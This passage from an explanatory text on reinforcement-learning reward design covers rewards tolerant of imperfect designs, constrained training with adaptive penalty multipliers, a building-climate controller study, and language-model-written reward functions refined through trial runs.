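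A second test used less polished rewards. Twelve graduate students wrote reward functions for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Half refined their rewards with the new method and half with ordinary PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained both methods on every reward. On a scale where 1 is the score with the benchmark's own reward, the new method averaged 0.94 and PPO on the students' rewards alone averaged 0.44. One student gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1 instead of the original 7.5. With this reward, PPO scored 0.30 and the new method scored 1.68.

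Three of the twelve rewards led to a score of zero with either method. Two had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The floor does not protect against this error, because a policy trained on such a reward never opens the cabinet, which sets the floor at zero. Any other policy meets that floor, so α does not rise.

Across the twelve rewards, the new method's score had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's score on the same reward, so the designer still needs an added reward that works to some extent, as well as a task reward. The method uses no more simulated steps than PPO, but it has to store and update two policies and four value estimates, which Lee and colleagues expect to be a problem for large language models. It is also not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

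### Choosing a limit instead of a penalty

A similar multiplier can set the size of a penalty. Constrained training asks the designer for a limit d on violations, such as two collisions per episode. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

where C(π) is the expected total of violations. The agent trains on r − λc, where c is the violation at each step, and the algorithm adjusts λ as it goes:

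λ ← max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d])

With a limit of two collisions and η = 0.1, the penalty for each collision rises by 0.3 when the agent averages five. If the agent later averages one, the penalty falls by 0.1.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for violations. With this penalty, PPO uses the task advantage minus λ times the violation advantage in place of the ordinary advantage. The textbook warns that training can oscillate. If λ reacts too slowly, the agent keeps breaking the limit, and if it reacts too strongly, the agent becomes overcautious.

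The designer still has to define what counts as a violation and choose a limit that a competent agent can meet. On the hidden path, where even good agents fell several times per episode, a limit of zero falls would make λ rise until the agents stopped moving. The limit applies only to the average, so it doesn't rule out violations in single episodes or during training.

According to *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints throughout deep learning, η is easier to choose than a penalty because changing the penalty changes which solution is best, while η mainly affects how training reaches it. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to the training time in one example and under 2% in another, both outside reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent usually also needs an extra critic for violations.

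Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared fixed and adjusted penalties for training a controller of a building's heating and cooling. The controller has to keep rooms within a comfortable range while minimising energy costs and carbon emissions. The researchers trained PPO agents with a fixed discomfort penalty taken from a public competition, with an automatically adjusted penalty, and with a projection, which replaces each action with the nearest one that a model of the building predicts will keep the rooms comfortable.

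The adjusted version multiplied the competition's penalty by a weight that started at 1 and could rise to 100. With η = 20 and a limit of 0.0003 on the average discomfort per step, an average of 0.0103 raised the weight by 0.2.

Agents with the projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start and performed best early in training. With longer training, their performance declined and the agents with the adjusted penalty overtook them. Agents with the fixed penalty didn't learn to keep the rooms comfortable, but Chen and colleagues tried only one fixed penalty in PPO, so a larger one might have worked. The longest comparison had only two runs per method.

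The fixed penalty was large enough in principle. Chen and colleagues estimated how large it needed to be with a planner, a program that uses a model of the building to calculate the best action at each step. On average, keeping the rooms comfortable was worthwhile once the penalty exceeded about a quarter of the value used in the competition. The PPO agents' problem was therefore probably in learning, not in the objective.

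The planner's results also show why a penalty tuned in one place may fail in another. One penalty setting scored 0.2% better than a strict comfort requirement on the 30 training scenarios but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings. A smaller penalty was 7.5% worse in training and 379% worse on the new buildings, because maintaining comfort takes more energy in some buildings and climates than in others. Adjusting the penalty automatically during training reduces the need to guess its size, but the result still depends on the buildings in the training set.

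### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can take over the rewriting. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a description of a task and asked for a reward function in Python. A PPO agent trained on this function for a trial of 500 episodes. If it succeeded less than 95% of the time, a program checked for two warning signs. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested that the agent was collecting bonuses without finishing the task. An average reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% suggested that the shaping was too weak.

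The language model then received its old code, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version. After up to three revisions, a new agent trained on the final function for 3,000 episodes.

The audit of first drafts found two common faults. Some functions gave so many small rewards that together they outweighed the reward for completing the task. One of them gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Others used the environment's interface incorrectly, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Bonuses that were too small to matter were rarer.

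In one run, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The first draft gave rewards of 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, and the trial agent succeeded 29% of the time. The revisions removed the reward for holding the key, raised the door reward to 0.3 and added a small penalty for getting stuck. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

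The table shows average success rates over ten runs on five of the nine grid tasks.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, goal (DoorKey) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door, box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Gap in a lava field | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
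| Goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most where the task had clear stages and an agent without shaping rarely succeeded. On the last two tasks, every kind of shaping did worse than no shaping.

The prompt for revisions also listed common faults to avoid, so the gains can't be credited to revision alone. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that included this advice and a full description of the interface in the first prompt. Revision then raised Haiku's success rate from 79.2% to 94.6% on DoorKey but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% on KeyCorridor. With Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, revision raised success from 91.1% to 99.9% on DoorKey and from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already at 99.5% on DoorKey before revision and rose from 62.7% to 77.9% on KeyCorridor.

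None of these six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though results varied so much that a real gain could easily go undetected in ten runs. A simpler procedure did at least as well with Haiku. It generated two drafts, revised both using only their scores, and kept the best function. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, it averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Clear instructions and a choice between several candidates may therefore matter more than detailed diagnostics.

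The diagnostics can also do harm when they don't suit the task. Simulated runners have no success rate, so the program recorded it as zero, wrongly flagged their high rewards as a reward loop, and led the model to remove useful terms. After the researchers fixed this, revised rewards still brought no reliable improvement. A one-legged hopper earned 882 on the standard reward after simply training for as many episodes as the original revision procedure used, compared with 525 under that procedure.

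The designer must provide a description of the task, a measure of success and an interface that reports facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. Running up to three trials adds at most 1,500 episodes to the 3,000 used in final training, an increase of up to 50%. The language model is cheap by comparison, at an estimated $9.49 for 462 successful responses, or about two cents each.
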